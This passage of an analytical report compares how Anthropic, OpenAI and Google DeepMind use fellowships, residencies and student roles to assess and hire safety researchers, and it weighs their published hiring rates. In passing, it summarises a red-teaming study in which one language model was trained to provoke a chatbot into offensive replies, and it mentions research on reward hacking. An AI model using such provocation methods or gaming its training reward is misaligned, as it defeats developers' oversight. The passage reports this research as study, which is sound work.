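That weakness became more important in 2026, when Anthropic opened the program to people who want such jobs. In January it still ran separate safety and security fellowships and asked applicants to choose between them. For security, Anthropic welcomed evidence from applicants' public work, such as previously unknown software flaws they had reported. By the summer it had added tracks in reinforcement learning, systems and performance, and economics and societal impacts, and it considered each applicant for all tracks by default.

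Some reinforcement learning fellows work on safety, but others may build training environments that make Claude more capable in their own area of expertise. For this track, Anthropic particularly wants people who are comfortable with large distributed systems and high-performance computing, but it describes the working arrangements and computing budget in the same terms as for safety fellows. That budget is generous for a paper but tiny compared with what training a leading model requires. A mentor can still judge whether a reinforcement learning fellow has good ideas and writes sound code, but will have to guess how well either would work at full scale.

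Anthropic also changed the motivation it asks for. In the spring it was still looking for people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI and move into safety research. For the broader program, it asks for people who want AI to be safe and beneficial for society and who want to move into AI research. Motivation is hard to assess because every applicant has a reason to claim the right one. On a safety project, a mentor at least sees whether the fellow cares if a result bears on real risks. A mentor sees this less often on a project to make Claude better at chemistry, for example. A safety team that later considered hiring a fellow from such a project would have good evidence of technical ability but would still need to find out how the fellow thinks about safety.

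The tracks have started to separate again. Anthropic, rather than Constellation, supports fellows who work on improving its models' capabilities, and it has said it wants them to apply separately. Its latest advertisement for economics and policy fellows has its own application form and offers a workspace in San Francisco and $4,615 a week in the US, about a fifth more than Anthropic offered safety fellows earlier in the year. On the current page for safety research, Anthropic also asks people to apply for that track alone. Safety fellows therefore go through something close to the original screen, but the program's overall results will increasingly include fellows whom no safety team has assessed.

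### How Anthropic decides whom to hire

Anthropic has become more open about the fellowship as a route to a job. For the pilot, it wanted people who were keen to continue in safety research afterwards, but didn't say where. It did say in the pilot announcement that a strong performance might indicate a good fit, and that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators. By August 2025 it was asking for interest in a job at Anthropic, though it has never guaranteed offers.

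Anthropic advertised for a program lead to build a leading pipeline for safety research and talent, and to work with its recruiters on placing successful fellows in full-time jobs at Anthropic or other safety organizations. It also said in the advertisement that the fellowship and similar programs had recently supplied most of the new hires in Alignment Science, so for that team, at least, watching people work before hiring them had become the normal way to recruit.

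Between a quarter and a half of fellows in earlier cohorts received a job offer, but Anthropic hasn't explained publicly how it chooses them, including who decides, how much the mentor's opinion counts, and whether fellows still have to go through the same interviews as other applicants for staff jobs. There doesn't appear to be a detailed public account from a former fellow or mentor either.

The mentor's opinion almost certainly matters a lot, because nobody else at Anthropic knows the fellow's work as well. But mentors have few fellows to compare. In the pilot, Anthropic named 14 potential mentors for 10 to 15 fellows, so a typical mentor would have worked closely with only one or two. Whoever made the final decision had to compare opinions from people with different standards. Comparing them should be easier now, because Anthropic has listed many of the same researchers as potential mentors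 for several cohorts.

Requiring fellows to interview again would make a considerable difference. After four months on a project, a mentor may like the fellow and may want to keep a useful co-author, whether or not they are the best candidate. An interviewer who has never met the fellow could correct for this bias. But another short brainstorm would repeat the weaknesses of the entry tests, and Anthropic could lose someone whose research it had already seen and liked.

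Fellows may well face at least one new interview before Anthropic hires them permanently. In early 2025 the fellowship's entry process was supposed to end with an hour-long interview on culture fit (whether someone shares the company's values and way of working), but the process Anthropic described that August didn't include one. If Anthropic still wants that interview, it would have to hold it after the fellowship. An offer also depends on whether a team has a vacancy, however good the fellow's research is. Fellows would do well to ask about vacancies when mentors pitch their projects, while they can still choose a different team.

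## How do OpenAI's Residency and Safety Fellowship differ as trials?

OpenAI's residents spend six months inside its research teams, where colleagues can see nearly everything they do. Its safety fellows work from outside its systems. An OpenAI safety team would probably learn much more about a resident than about a fellow, but few residents seem to work on safety, while all the fellows do.

### How OpenAI chooses residents

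Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from an information session Hehir gave in August 2024, which OpenAI posted the following March. She looks first at what applicants have already made, ideally on a personal website or in their public code. She also likes to see that they have worked with other engineers on a shared codebase, something Anthropic's mentors often can't find out even during a fellowship.

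Applicants then have interviews in mathematics and coding, and behavioral interviews that often return to OpenAI's mission. Hehir said that giving residents the staff interviews would favor people who already know machine learning and so defeat the purpose of the program. Because the tests differ, her claim of an equal technical bar is hard to interpret, but she probably meant that OpenAI is as strict with residents about mathematics and coding as it is with staff about machine learning. Residents arrive without some of the knowledge OpenAI expects of staff, and OpenAI uses the six months to see whether they can learn it.

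OpenAI has put more emphasis over time on how fast people learn. In its October 2024 advertisement, *Residency 2025*, OpenAI preferred applicants with achievements in another field, such as a large software system, a contest prize or highly cited papers. In the 2026 version, it said it valued "trajectory over any particular archetype" and welcomed hackers and startup founders too. A trial is well suited to judging how quickly someone is improving, because a lab has to see them at least twice, some time apart, and an interview measures what they can do on one day.

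In the last step, matching, Hehir asks candidates what excites them and what they are good at, then looks for a team that needs those skills and has the capacity to host someone. Andrin recalled interviewing with a couple of teams. Candidates can't judge the options very well because much of the work is confidential even after they sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some teams can't host anyone, so a strong applicant who fits one of them can miss out.

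OpenAI used to start residents in cohorts, but by the time of the session it had moved to rolling start dates because fixed dates didn't fit its teams' changing hiring needs. A resident now joins when a team has room. That should improve the odds of a vacancy at the end of the residency, although a research team's plans can change in six months.

### Six months inside a team

A resident works very closely with a mentor for the first 60 to 90 days, starting with an initial project. The resident then has three or four months for the main project. During that time, the mentor acts more like a coach, helping the resident avoid dead ends but not setting daily tasks. Residents give presentations halfway through and at the end.

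The midterm presentation comes at about the time the close mentoring ends, so OpenAI's team can compare how the resident works with a lot of help and then with much less. Because residents do two projects, one unlucky topic also matters less than it would in Anthropic's fellowship. But the main project is at most as long as an Anthropic fellowship, so OpenAI is no better able to see whether a slow, ambitious idea pays off.

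Andrin described *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper by others on his team, as an example of what a resident might do in six months. The researchers had a model solve math problems step by step and trained a second model to judge whether each step was correct. They could then generate many solutions and choose the one the second model rated highest. A resident on such a project would collect the data, train the second model, and work out what to change when the results were disappointing, which is most of a researcher's job.

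Residents also work alongside the people they hope to join, in the office three days a week. A mentor with only one resident can still compare them with permanent staff who do similar work. Some mentors were once residents, so they have a good idea of what to expect from someone after three months. One former resident told Hehir that becoming permanent staff didn't feel any different, except that they had become a lot faster.

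The mentor's double role is a weakness. Hehir described the mentor as the resident's friend and advocate, but the mentor is presumably also the main source of evidence when OpenAI decides whether to make an offer. It is hard to be frank about someone you have spent six months trying to help. The presentations could correct for this if people from other teams attend, but Hehir didn't say who attends.

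The program's staff have a similar incentive. The Residency belongs to OpenAI's recruiting department. OpenAI's advertisement for someone to run it, *Program Manager, Emerging Talent Recruiting & Programs*, lists duties that include midterm reviews, tracking how many residents the company hires, and "supporting high conversion outcomes into full-time roles". Someone with that job isn't well placed to tell a team that a resident isn't good enough. Hehir did say that OpenAI doesn't try to keep everyone, because it knowingly takes some risks in whom it admits. This fits Lazear's reasoning. The company has hired professional poker players through the program, and that risk makes much more sense for an employer that is willing to reject people later.

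### Why residents don't compete for jobs

According to Hehir, residents don't compete for a limited number of permanent places. Any of them can get an offer, even if several work on the same team.

Whether residents compete for a job affects how they behave, and so what a mentor can learn about them. If two residents knew that only one could stay, each would have a reason to keep good ideas private and avoid helping the other fix broken code, and both might hide how much help they needed. The team would then learn who was better at competing, rather than who would make a good colleague.

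It also affects the hiring decision. Suppose a team has two residents, and each independently has an even chance of being good enough for a permanent job. A quarter of the time both will be good enough, and a team with one place must reject a good researcher. Another quarter of the time neither will be, and a team that expects to fill its place may hire the better of the two anyway. A team that applies a fixed standard would hire both residents in the first case and nobody in the second.

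However, the team can do this only if it has the budget to hire everyone who meets the standard. OpenAI's newer terms make that budget less certain.

### What OpenAI says about jobs afterwards

OpenAI announced the Residency ahead of the first cohort in April 2022, calling it "a pathway to a full-time role at OpenAI". In the October 2024 advertisement, OpenAI expected residents to become full-time contributors over the six months and required them to be available to join the company afterwards. OpenAI made its firmest commitment in a 2025 copy of the Residency page, saying it extended full-time offers to residents who performed well, to start as soon as they finished. In July 2025, Lazarus reported that nearly all residents who performed well got an offer.

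In its December 2025 advertisement for 2026 residents, OpenAI now said that "some Residents may be considered" for full-time roles, depending on performance and business needs. Residents had to be open to consideration for a permanent job but no longer had to be available for one.

OpenAI had already cited "business needs" in an earlier version of the Residency page, which a user quoted in the forum thread *AI Researcher residency at OpenAI*. That version gave them as the reason for opening places on a rolling basis. Business needs limited how many people could get in at that point, and under the 2026 terms they can also limit how many stay.

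OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained the change. It may just be legal caution, because the older wording came close to a promise, or it may mean that teams no longer have room for every good resident. The hiring results for the 2026 residents would help settle this, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published them.

If the new terms mean what they say, a resident's prospects depend on two things:

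chance of an offer = chance of performing well × chance that a suitable job is then open

A resident with an 80% chance of performing well and a 75% chance of a vacancy would have a 60% chance of an offer, and could do little about the vacancy. If the resident got no offer, another lab couldn't tell whether OpenAI had found them weak or had run out of jobs, unless it spoke to their mentor. OpenAI would also lose out, since it would have spent six months finding out that someone was good before a rival hired them. And two residents on a team with one vacancy would be competing with each other, contrary to what Hehir told applicants in 2024.

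OpenAI has also begun to hire some beginners without a trial of this kind. In April 2026 it advertised a small cohort for current undergraduates and recent graduates, especially those with top results in mathematics or programming contests. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* posting offers them full-time jobs that start with a month-long research bootcamp, after which they match with a permanent team. The company uses that month to help decide where people it has already hired will work. It evidently puts a lot of trust in contest results, and it calls exceptional reasoning ability one of the strongest predictors of success in frontier AI research. Someone with the same ability but a less conventional record may still need the Residency to prove it.

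### Which residents work on safety?

The Residency serves all of OpenAI's research, so safety teams share its residents with other teams. In 2024 OpenAI was taking a little over 30 residents a year. If a tenth joined safety teams, those teams would get about three a year in total. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish where it places residents, and there is little public evidence of placements on safety teams.

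The closest thing to a safety residency was a position OpenAI advertised in 2024 on its Model Behavior team. The team used alignment methods, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, to shape how models behave. But the resident's likely tasks included designing tests of "creative intelligence" and building new behaviors into the models behind ChatGPT. A mentor there would learn whether the resident could use some of safety researchers' methods, but not much about their judgment on safety questions.

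The careers of former participants are more encouraging. Dan Mossing, a former neuroscientist who went through the Residency, now leads OpenAI's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. In his mentor profile, MATS's *Dan Mossing*, he says he is most interested in simple, practical methods for making models safer. It isn't clear which team he joined as a resident, so he may have moved into this work later. Jonathan Ward came through the older Scholars and Fellows programs, and when OpenAI announced the Residency, it said he would return in 2022 as a researcher on its Alignment team. He credited his mentor and his access to the company's infrastructure, among other things, with helping him develop research taste. However, both men appear in OpenAI's publicity for the Residency, so their cases are little evidence of how often a safety team hires someone this way.

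### How the Safety Fellowship selects people

The Safety Fellowship takes people who already want to do safety research. Applications for the first cohort closed on May 3, 2026, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by July 25, about seven weeks before the start. It said it would prioritize research ability, technical judgment and execution over specific credentials. It also welcomed people from social science, privacy and human-computer interaction, some of whom would have little chance in the Residency's mathematics and coding interviews.

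In its announcement, OpenAI asked for reference contacts but didn't describe any tests or interviews. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* that applicants would need letters of reference. This small difference matters for selection because OpenAI can phone a contact and ask how the applicant compares with other people they have supervised, while a letter contains only what the referee chose to write. Constellation staff support the fellowship, and applicants sent their questions to a Constellation address, so Constellation may also have helped choose the fellows.

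### Can the Safety Fellowship work as a trial?

Fellows have until February 5, 2027 to produce a paper, benchmark, dataset or something similar. They have an OpenAI mentor but no access to the company's internal systems. A fellow could, for example, use the public interface to build a benchmark of how AI agents respond to human oversight. To study what happens inside a model, the fellow would normally have to use an open one.

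A mentor can see from this whether a fellow asks good questions and designs sound experiments. A benchmark or dataset gives further evidence, because OpenAI's own teams can try it and see whether it helps them. But the mentor won't see how the fellow copes with a large internal codebase that colleagues keep changing, which was a big part of Andrin's residency. Fellows may also work remotely, in which case a mentor might know them mainly from calls, messages and drafts.

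OpenAI didn't mention jobs at the company when it announced the fellowship. Anthropic raised the possibility of a job even in its pilot, and now tells applicants what share of past fellows joined its staff. OpenAI couldn't give such a figure for a first cohort, but it could have said it hoped to hire some of them. It may have left this out on purpose, because a fellow who hopes for an offer has a reason to avoid embarrassing findings about OpenAI's models, and a mentor would then learn less about the fellow's honesty and judgment.

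A mentor's recommendation may also not lead to a job if the mentor's team has been disbanded by the time the fellowship ends. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in 2024 and a third in February 2026, and that the fellowship kept outside researchers at arm's length. Still, OpenAI has many safety researchers who could use what they learn about a fellow. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, a page for people applying to work with OpenAI mentors through MATS, tentatively lists 18.

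The MATS arrangement gives OpenAI another way to watch outsiders at work. Fellows need much the same abilities as in the Safety Fellowship and produce similar outputs, though they can also build production-quality software tools. Most work closely with one or two mentors on a project that fits the mentors' ongoing research, such as a system that approves or denies a coding agent's requests for extra permissions. Mentors who already work on a problem know how hard it is, so they may be able to judge a MATS fellow more accurately than they could judge someone whose independent project is new to both of them.

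The Safety Fellowship is therefore best seen as a source of calibrated references. After nearly five months, a mentor should know much more about a fellow's research ability than an interviewer could learn, and can share this with a hiring manager who has the same standards. That might be nearly enough to hire someone for a job that is mostly independent safety research. For a job training or monitoring OpenAI's internal models, the company would still have to test the engineering skills that a resident demonstrates every day.

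As of early December 2026, the first fellows are a little over halfway through. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced who they are or what they are working on, and it is too early to know how many it will hire. After February, former fellows on OpenAI's staff or any mention of jobs in an advertisement for a second cohort would suggest that the fellowship can lead to a job.

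## How do student researcher roles feed Google DeepMind's safety teams?

Google DeepMind's safety teams can watch a student work for up to about six months, but the role can't lead directly to a permanent job. The student normally returns to university and may apply years later or join another lab. Google doesn't appear to publish how many of its student researchers it later hires, for safety or other work. Members of the safety teams also supervise dozens of people outside the company and may learn more about future colleagues that way.

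### How a student reaches a safety team

Only people enrolled in a bachelor's, master's or doctoral program can become student researchers. At Google DeepMind, they work in person with a host team for 12 to 24 weeks. Because research teams across Google share one application, a student who wants to work on safety may end up on a team that does something else. Google reviews applications as they arrive and may stop early once its projects are full, so a strong student who applies late can miss a suitable safety project.

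Some safety researchers seem to have looked for students more directly. Google DeepMind's undated *DeepMind Student Intern Interest Form* is for students interested in London internships that combine machine learning with safety, security and privacy. They have to describe an exciting recent project of their own, then one by somebody else, and explain why they enjoyed reading about it. The second question is an easy way to learn what a student thinks good research looks like, which a transcript doesn't show.

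Timo Kaufmann, a doctoral student in Munich, began a six-month student researcher role with Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team in London on June 8, according to LMU Munich's *Timo Kaufmann at Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher* (2026). The team studies how people can reliably oversee increasingly capable models. He should be finishing about now. The team will know a lot about how he does safety research inside Google, but if he goes back to finish his doctorate, it will have to wait to hire him.

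### Why the delay matters

Google says in its American and Canadian advertisements that it prefers students who will return to their degree, and NDTV's *Google Student Researcher 2026 Applications Close on March 31* reported the same preference in India. The rule against converting the role into a permanent job also covers undergraduates and master's students, according to Google's *Student Researcher, BS/MS, Fall 2026*. Google used almost the same wording for an earlier intake. Former student researchers can apparently still apply for a job after graduating, through the same process as anyone else.

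A second-year doctoral student could be three years away from a full-time job, and some of what the host learned about them will be out of date by then. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say that when Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team assesses engineering skill, it mostly cares how productive someone will be with strong coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the team works on the most severe risks from advanced AI.) A host who supervised a student in 2023 has probably never seen that student use a coding agent. What the host learned about the student's judgment, or how they take criticism, should stay accurate for longer.

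The delay also reduces Google DeepMind's advantage over other employers somewhat. In Lazear's theory, a firm gains from hiring a risky worker partly because it knows something its rivals don't. When a project ends, only the host team knows how much help the student needed. Three years later, the student will have published other papers that every lab can read, and the host may have moved to a rival, taking that knowledge along. Researchers do move between these labs. For example, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability (understanding models by studying what happens inside them), previously worked at Anthropic.

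Waiting to make a hiring decision has some benefits. Google DeepMind can see whether anyone built on a student's work and whether the student's next project was as good, while Anthropic may have to decide about a fellow whose paper is still a draft. Students may also behave more naturally when no offer depends on their time in the role. They still want a paper and a good reference, but they have less reason to avoid a risky question, and the host doesn't have to argue for an offer.

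The delay could make each hire expensive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a host would gladly hire a particular student, and that there is a 60% chance the student still wants a safety job at a company after graduating, a 70% chance the team is hiring then, and a 50% chance the student picks Google DeepMind over other offers. The student would then have a 21% chance of joining, so the team would need almost five such students for each hire. At Google's American pay for doctoral students, 24 weeks of full-time work costs about $54,000 to $72,000, or between $260,000 and $345,000 in salary per hire, even if every student turns out to be good enough. As with Anthropic's fellowship, though, the money also pays for research.

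Google has other student roles that are better suited to hiring. *Research Intern, PhD, Summer 2027* (2026) is for doctoral students in their penultimate year. It lasts 12 to 14 weeks, pays the same as the Student Researcher Program and has no rule against conversion. An intern would typically graduate about a year later, when the host still remembers them fairly well. However, the advertisement describes work at Google Research and doesn't mention Google DeepMind, so the role may be of little use to the safety teams.

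Google DeepMind's *Master Level Student Researcher, France* role offers six months in Paris or Grenoble and may lead to a doctorate that the company supervises jointly with a French university. The doctorate would give the company several more years to assess a student before deciding on a job. The company says the doctorate doesn't follow automatically, and the placements are in its Frontier AI unit, with no particular focus on safety.

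### What happened to earlier students

Ethan Perez's career shows how a rival lab can benefit. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a DeepMind chatbot and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. The chatbot gave 18,444 such replies to half a million questions. When they trained the question-writing model to provoke the chatbot, it succeeded more than 40% of the time with one setting, mostly by asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The work used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, which made it a much better test of research inside a lab than a project on a small public model.

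Perez listed both DeepMind and New York University as affiliations and used a university email address, so he was probably an intern or something similar, though the author list doesn't give his job title. All eight of his co-authors were at DeepMind and could have assessed his work. DeepMind got an influential safety paper from the arrangement, but *Ethan Perez*, a profile from the research organization FAR.AI, lists Anthropic as his employer and DeepMind among his earlier workplaces.

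Stanislav Fort's website lists a research internship at DeepMind, followed by a job on Anthropic's alignment team, a job leading the language model team at Stability AI, and then research at Google DeepMind on subjects that include safety and security. The internship may have helped him get the later job, but by then Google DeepMind could also judge him on his work at Anthropic and Stability AI. At least one other former DeepMind intern has returned as a research scientist, though on its science team.

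It is hard to find a current member of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team who publicly traces their job to a student role. There may be several, since people often leave internships out of short biographies. Even so, a handful of careers wouldn't show what share of student researchers later join, particularly because former interns with no later public record would be missing.

### Mentoring people outside Google

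The AGI Safety and Alignment Team has been more open about its work with outsiders. In a February 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind said that about ten of the team's members did substantial mentoring outside the company. Over the previous year, they had supervised around 50 researchers, who produced about 25 papers. That is about five researchers per mentor in a year, while a typical mentor in Anthropic's pilot would have had one or two.

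Mentors who have supervised more people can compare them more easily. Nanda has worked with about 60 participants in MATS, the independent fellowship, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. When he calls someone one of the best he has supervised, a hiring manager learns far more than from the same praise by a mentor who has had only one other fellow. Such calibrated references are rare in a young field. Others on the team have supervised fewer people, but still enough to make useful comparisons. Erik Jenner, who joined in February 2025 after a doctorate at Berkeley, has mentored more than a dozen, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*.

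Nanda also tests people for much longer than the labs do before he takes them on. For the MATS cohort that started its main research in January 2026, he asked applicants to spend 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. He planned to take about 32 into a paid five-week online phase, which ended with two full-time weeks of research in pairs. About eight would then go on to 12 weeks of research in person. Anthropic's entry tests are much shorter, so it learns less from them about how applicants do research.

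During those 12 weeks, Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours in all. An Anthropic fellow probably gets about as much time with a mentor, but here each pair shares it, and Nanda has to work out who came up with the good ideas. That gets easier if they stay on. Many of his MATS researchers continue for another 3 to 12 months, which can be longer than any of the labs' own trials.

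Some papers include a statement of who did what. According to the contribution statement in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), one outside researcher with MATS funding built the test environments, trained all the models, ran all the analyses and wrote the paper, while Nanda and Josh Engels advised and gave feedback. (Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.) Anthropic and OpenAI can read that statement too, so the only extra information the advisers have is how much feedback the researcher needed.

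Google also pays very little for this arrangement, because MATS covers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, housing and travel, while Google DeepMind provides the mentor. By comparison, Anthropic spends roughly $127,000 on each of its own fellows, not counting mentor time. People don't have to be students to work with a Google DeepMind mentor through MATS, so the team can get to know software engineers and independent researchers who couldn't apply to the student researcher program.

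Outside projects test general research skills better than skills specific to Google, a weakness that comes from how the projects are chosen. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, explained in the February 2025 post that he wants its own research either to use what a lab has and outsiders don't, such as enormous computing power, or to feed into Google's practice. When a member wants to do something important that fits neither description, Shah is more likely to suggest an outside collaboration or mentoring through MATS. Outside projects are therefore often ones the team has decided it doesn't need to do internally.

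Shah wrote that Google makes everything "medium hard", including things that are normally easy and things that are normally impossible. Experiments took longer and the software broke more often than during his doctorate. Someone who does excellent work on a small open model may hate those conditions, and an outside mentor has little way of knowing. Hosting that person in the office as a student researcher should give the team a much better idea. This matters more now that Farquhar and Shah expect the team to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice.

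### Who benefits from what mentors learn

By July 2026, many of the people the team had advised were working full-time in safety. Farquhar and Shah said some were at Google DeepMind and many were at Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and elsewhere. They gave no numbers, but their wording suggests that most of the people the team trained and assessed now work for other organizations.

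In a September 2025 interview with Nanda, an interviewer from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours said he had mentored about 50 people, with seven doing important work at frontier AI companies and several in government or regulatory roles. If those seven were the only ones hired by frontier companies, at most about 14% had joined Google DeepMind, and probably fewer, since the seven were counted across all such companies. Some of the others had presumably only just finished their mentorship, and some may not have wanted a lab job.

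Engels, one of those who did join, was a doctoral student in Max Tegmark's group at MIT and did research under Nanda. MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)* now lists him as a research scientist on the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Arthur Conmy, another of Nanda's former MATS researchers, leads applied interpretability at Google DeepMind. Both had already done excellent interpretability research before Nanda supervised them through MATS, so other labs had good reason to want them too. Nanda hardly needed months of working with them to learn that they were talented, though that time may have helped him judge whether they would fit his team.

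Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored in an earlier MATS cohort, went to the government instead. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists his current job as Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute may have benefited from Nanda's mentoring without having to run its own trial.

Hiring is only one of the team's reasons for mentoring. On Lazear's theory, mentoring looks like a bad deal for Google, because it uses the time of some of its scarcest people, who learn which newcomers are good, and then loses many of the good ones. The team could presumably have used more of them, since in February 2025 it called people by far its biggest bottleneck. But Farquhar and Shah call mentoring a substantial investment in the field's capabilities, and a team that wants advanced AI to go well gains something when a good researcher goes to Anthropic. They also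 list the chance to mentor among the reasons to join the team, so mentoring helps them recruit the mentors themselves.

Google DeepMind can also hire researchers who were mentored by other labs' staff. Some MATS mentors come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and someone who spent 12 weeks with one of them can apply to Google DeepMind with the resulting paper and the mentor's reference. Which lab hires a good researcher may depend as much on timing as on who knows them best. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team expected to hold no other public hiring round that year. Someone who finished a project with one of its members that summer might have had to wait months to apply, while another lab could make an offer straight away.

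## How many participants are hired, and what do the reported rates show?

Anthropic had probably hired 50 to 70 of its fellows for safety work by the summer of 2026. OpenAI takes on about 30 residents a year and seems to keep most of them, though it hasn't said how many. Google has no comparable figure because its student roles can't lead straight to a job. The labs' figures come mostly from recruiting material, and none of them shows how many participants a lab would have hired without its program.

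### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published four rates between December 2025 and about July 2026, two for people who joined and two for job offers.

Anthropic said in a post on December 11, 2025, that 40% of its first cohort of fellows had joined the company full-time (summarized in Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Expands AI Fellowship*, 2025). Anthropic had planned for 10 to 15 fellows, so this was probably four to six people, and one more or one fewer would have changed the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. If six out of 15 joined, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 20% to 64%, so the result is barely consistent with a program that normally hires one fellow in five.

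About a month later, in an advertisement for its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. It used the same sentence in its advertisement for security fellows, without a separate figure for security, and was still using it in March. By May it said instead that between 25% and 50% of fellows had received an offer, depending on the cohort.

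Offer rates in small cohorts vary a lot by chance, which may explain some of that range. Suppose every cohort had 30 fellows and each fellow had a 37% chance of an offer. About a third of cohorts would then have an offer rate below 28% or above 46%, with no change in the fellows or in Anthropic's standards. The number of vacancies presumably varied too.

In an announcement from around July 2026, Anthropic said that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined it to work full-time on AI safety. This looks like a fall from "over 40%", but it may not be one, because the January figure was for offers and this one is for people who joined. The two are related as follows:

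joining rate = offer rate × acceptance rate

If 41% of fellows received offers and 87% of those accepted, just under 36% would join, and both of Anthropic's statements would be true of the same people. But this doesn't establish that fellows accept about 87% of offers, because both published figures are minimums and they cover different cohorts. The newer figure also seems to exclude fellows who joined Anthropic in non-safety roles. Some fellows may have left without an offer and joined later through normal hiring, in which case the share who joined wouldn't exactly equal the offer rate multiplied by the acceptance rate.

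The December joining rate and the January offer rate may well cover mostly the same people, since few later fellows could have finished by January. If so, almost everyone who got an offer accepted it.

If 35% of the just over 200 participants by then were hired, that would be about 70 people. This is a rough estimate because the 200 probably includes fellows who are still in the program, while the 35% covers past cohorts. If 50 of the 200 were still in the program, the number hired would be about 53. Some recent fellows may also have had too little time to get a job at Anthropic, so their cohorts' hiring rate could still rise.

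Even 53 is around ten times as many people as joined from the first cohort, so Anthropic has greatly expanded the program without a large fall in the share it hires. It probably both found many good candidates it had been missing and had many more jobs to fill.

### OpenAI's figures

In OpenAI's August 2024 information session, Hehir said the Residency had a "really high conversion rate" but didn't give a number. If OpenAI kept 60% to 90% of that year's 30 or so residents, it would have gained about 18 to 27 researchers, probably only a few of them in safety.

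Lazarus reported in 2025 that nearly every resident who performs well receives an offer. This is close to circular, because the people who judge residents' performance are largely the people who decide on offers. The statement is also compatible with very different offer rates. In a group of 30 residents, it would be true if OpenAI judged that 28 had performed well and made offers to 27 of them, an offer rate of 90%. It would also be true if OpenAI judged that only ten had performed well and made offers to all ten, a rate of 33%.

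If the statement was accurate, OpenAI rarely turned away a resident it thought was good just because the team had no vacancy, but it has since made offers conditional on business needs.

Hehir's only exact figure was that every resident who had received an offer had accepted it. Lazarus repeated this almost a year later and attributed it to her, so the claim probably dates from the same session, before Meta began offering AI researchers enormous sums. A perfect record is impressive but easier to achieve with few offers. If OpenAI had made 40 offers by then, 40 acceptances would still be compatible with a long-run acceptance rate of about 93%. Teams may also not make offers to residents who have said they plan to leave. Still, residents have given up another career and often moved to San Francisco, so it isn't surprising that most want to stay.

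### Comparison with other programs

Independent fellowships report much higher rates than Anthropic does, but they count jobs at any employer. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page, over 80% of the first Astra cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at organizations including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. In a forum post advertising the fellowship, bruce wrote that 80% had "landed" full-time safety jobs after it. A fellow who found a safety job and then left the field would count under bruce's wording but not Constellation's.

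Astra's 80% can't be compared with Anthropic's 35%. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows into safety work elsewhere, so its rate on Astra's definition would be higher than 35%, perhaps much higher. The share of Astra fellows who joined any single organization must be far below 80%. For some fellows, though, Astra was in effect an extended work trial, because they got jobs with the people who had watched them work. Michael Chen worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during the fellowship and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Aryan Bhatt joined Redwood Research, where his mentor worked.

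In a June announcement, MATS (2026) also reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security, the same figure it had used when recruiting for an earlier cohort. Leaving out recent alumni means everyone counted has had at least a year to find work, which makes the rate look better compared with Anthropic's.

"Working in AI safety" can also include people with no employer. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, and 78% of respondents said they were working on alignment. This included 49% who had a job or internship in alignment or the related field of AI control, and 29% who were doing research independently. Only 46% of alumni completed the survey, and those whose careers had gone well were probably more likely to reply. It isn't clear whether the current 80% includes independent researchers.

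Conversion rates for ordinary internships are a better comparison for a lab's joining rate because they count only jobs with the host employer. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) surveyed 284 organizations for its 2026 report. NACE's *Intern Conversion Rate Hits Highest Mark in Five Years* reports that 63.1% of interns from 2024–25 became full-time employees and that 88.3% of those with an offer accepted it. These rates imply that about 71% of interns received offers.

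Anthropic therefore hires a much smaller share of its fellows than a typical American employer hires of its interns. Most employers use internships to fill routine graduate jobs and plan the number of places accordingly. Anthropic's fellowship has other aims besides hiring, so its lower rate doesn't mean the program is worse.

Law firms are an extreme case. NALP (2026), an American association for legal recruitment, reports that firms made offers to 97% of the law students in their main 2025 summer programs, and students accepted 89.4% of those offers. This means firms do almost all of their screening before the summer starts. They may learn a lot about the students during the program, but it hardly ever changes their decision.

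| Program | Reported rate | What the rate counts | Participants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Over 35% | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety | Past cohorts, as of about July 2026 |
| OpenAI Residency | "Really high" | Stayed at OpenAI full-time | Residents up to August 2024 |
| Astra Fellowship | Over 80% | Full-time safety job at any organization | First cohort |
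| MATS | 80% | Working in safety or security anywhere | Alumni who finished before 2025 |
| US internships | 63.1% | Joined the host employer | 2024–25 interns |
| US law-firm summer programs | 97% | Received an offer from the host firm | Second-year students, summer 2025 |

Hiring rates also change with the economy. According to NACE's *Intern Offer and Conversion Rates Fall, Acceptances Rise*, employers made offers to two-thirds of their 2023 interns but only 62% of their 2024 interns, the lowest share in five years. The rate rose by nearly ten points the next year. Interns can't have improved that much in a year, so most of the change must have come from employers' hiring plans or from which employers answered the survey. If Anthropic's offer rate fell sharply next year, a hiring slowdown would be at least as likely an explanation as weaker fellows.

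### Selection, learning and the trial itself

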